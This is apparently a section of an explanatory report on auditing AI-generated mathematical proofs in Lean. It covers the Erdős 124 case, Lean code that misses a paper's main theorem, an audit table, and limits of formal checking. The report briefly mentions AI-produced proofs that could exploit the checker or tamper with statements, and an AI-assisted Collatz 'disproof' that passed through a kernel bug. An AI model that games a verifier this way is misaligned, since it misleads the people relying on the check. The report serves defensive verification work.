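Aristotle proved the easier version. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, explained in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a forum discussion that Anh Nguyễn started, that the harder version is the one in the original 1996 paper and that the proof appears to have no bearing on it. The easier version comes from two 1997 problem collections, in which Bloom thinks Erdős may have misstated his own problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted "a key hypothesis".

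Lean checked the proof correctly. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle, thought the formal statement captured a slightly stronger form of the website's version, and Bloom agreed that Erdős had asked the question in at least one source. The mismatch was between what Erdős wrote in 1997 and what he had asked a year earlier, so finding it took someone who knew the earlier paper. Buzzard had asked for this kind of confirmation before anyone celebrated. He also wanted someone to check that the problem was still unsolved, because Lean can't check whether a result is new.

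Sometimes the formal proof covers only part of what a paper claims. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always proves the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

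### Auditing a formal proof

Lean's manual describes increasingly strict checks for proofs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit the software instead of proving the theorem.

| What could be wrong | How to find it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| An unfinished step | List the axioms the proof uses | One command |
| An added assumption | The same list | One command to see it, a mathematician to judge it |
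| Code that tampers with the check or changes the statement's meaning | Run a tool called Comparator, which rechecks the proof in isolation against a separate copy of the statement | Some technical skill and a trusted copy |
| A bug in the kernel | Recheck the proof with a separately written kernel | Some technical skill |
| A statement that isn't the intended one | Read the statement and every definition it depends on | Knowledge of Lean and of the field |

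Authors mark an unfinished step with "sorry", Lean's version of the unconfirmed flag. It works better than the flags in earlier sections because Lean tracks it automatically. If a theorem depends on another theorem that contains a "sorry", however many steps back, a warning appears in the first theorem's list of axioms. Citing an unfinished result elsewhere therefore doesn't remove the flag, as repetition in newspapers did for the "Brazilian aardvark".

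An added assumption can be legitimate. *Unit fractions with semiprime denominators* (2026), a proof written with AI help, openly depends on an inequality by the mathematician Ramanujan that the Lean code assumes without proof. A non-expert can see that the proof makes this assumption but can't tell whether it is safe.

The kernel can also fail. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, which passed only because of a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after it was reported, according to de Moura, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written kernel didn't have this bug, although Lean's release notes (2026) mention that it had a different one. Two independent checkers are therefore safer than one, as with the volunteers and AI models that identified animals,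 but a determined attacker might find a flaw in each.

Auditing the statement takes the most expertise. Tao warns that subtle errors are a particular risk if an AI system wrote both the statement and the proof. One remedy is to have other people write the statement beforehand. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used Comparator to confirm that Claude had proved the statement already in Mathlib.

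Even careful people get statements wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, reports that contributors had fixed 291 unfaithful statements in a collection of 7,559. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful, though only three of them weakened the intended claim. The project uses several methods to find such errors:

- Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics reviews every contribution.
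- Contributors add small test theorems for new definitions. Trying to prove that 3*x* + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition.
- AI systems regularly try to prove and disprove the statements. When they succeed, the usual reason is that the statement was wrong, so people inspect every apparent solution to an open problem.

How much an expert has to read depends on the theorem. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes only whole numbers, addition and powers. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of its 26 exceptional groups. Those 5,600 lines are still only about one in every 7,700 lines of the full proof, so the formalisation has greatly reduced the work for experts.

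Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would have passed. This argument works well for ruling out definitions that are too narrow, but a definition that was too broad would let extra groups onto the list and make the theorem easier to prove.

### Why most claims have no such checker

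A mathematical claim can be written out completely, and whether it follows from the axioms depends only on the text. Mathematicians also largely agree on the rules of proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI systems on open problems, can therefore treat an accepted proof as definitive, not just as evidence.

Computer programs can have some of the same advantages. Participants in Wen and colleagues' study typically tried a program on two or three inputs, whereas a formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Someone still has to write the specification, and may leave out something users need.

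Claims about the world need observations as well as logic. The argument in the earlier report on a blood-pressure drug could be written in Lean, with the results of the two studies as assumptions. A proof that the drug prevents strokes would pass the kernel's check only with a further assumption that lowering blood pressure with this drug has the same effect as having low blood pressure naturally. Someone with no medical training could then see the missing premise, but finding out whether it is true would take a doctor and probably another trial.

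The civil servant's report on welfare law also involves legal terms that require judgment. A programmer could formalise the rule that reduces a payment after a missed appointment, and Lean could confirm that the department's software follows it. But if the rule makes an exception for a "reasonable excuse", someone has to decide what counts as one, and lawyers may disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.
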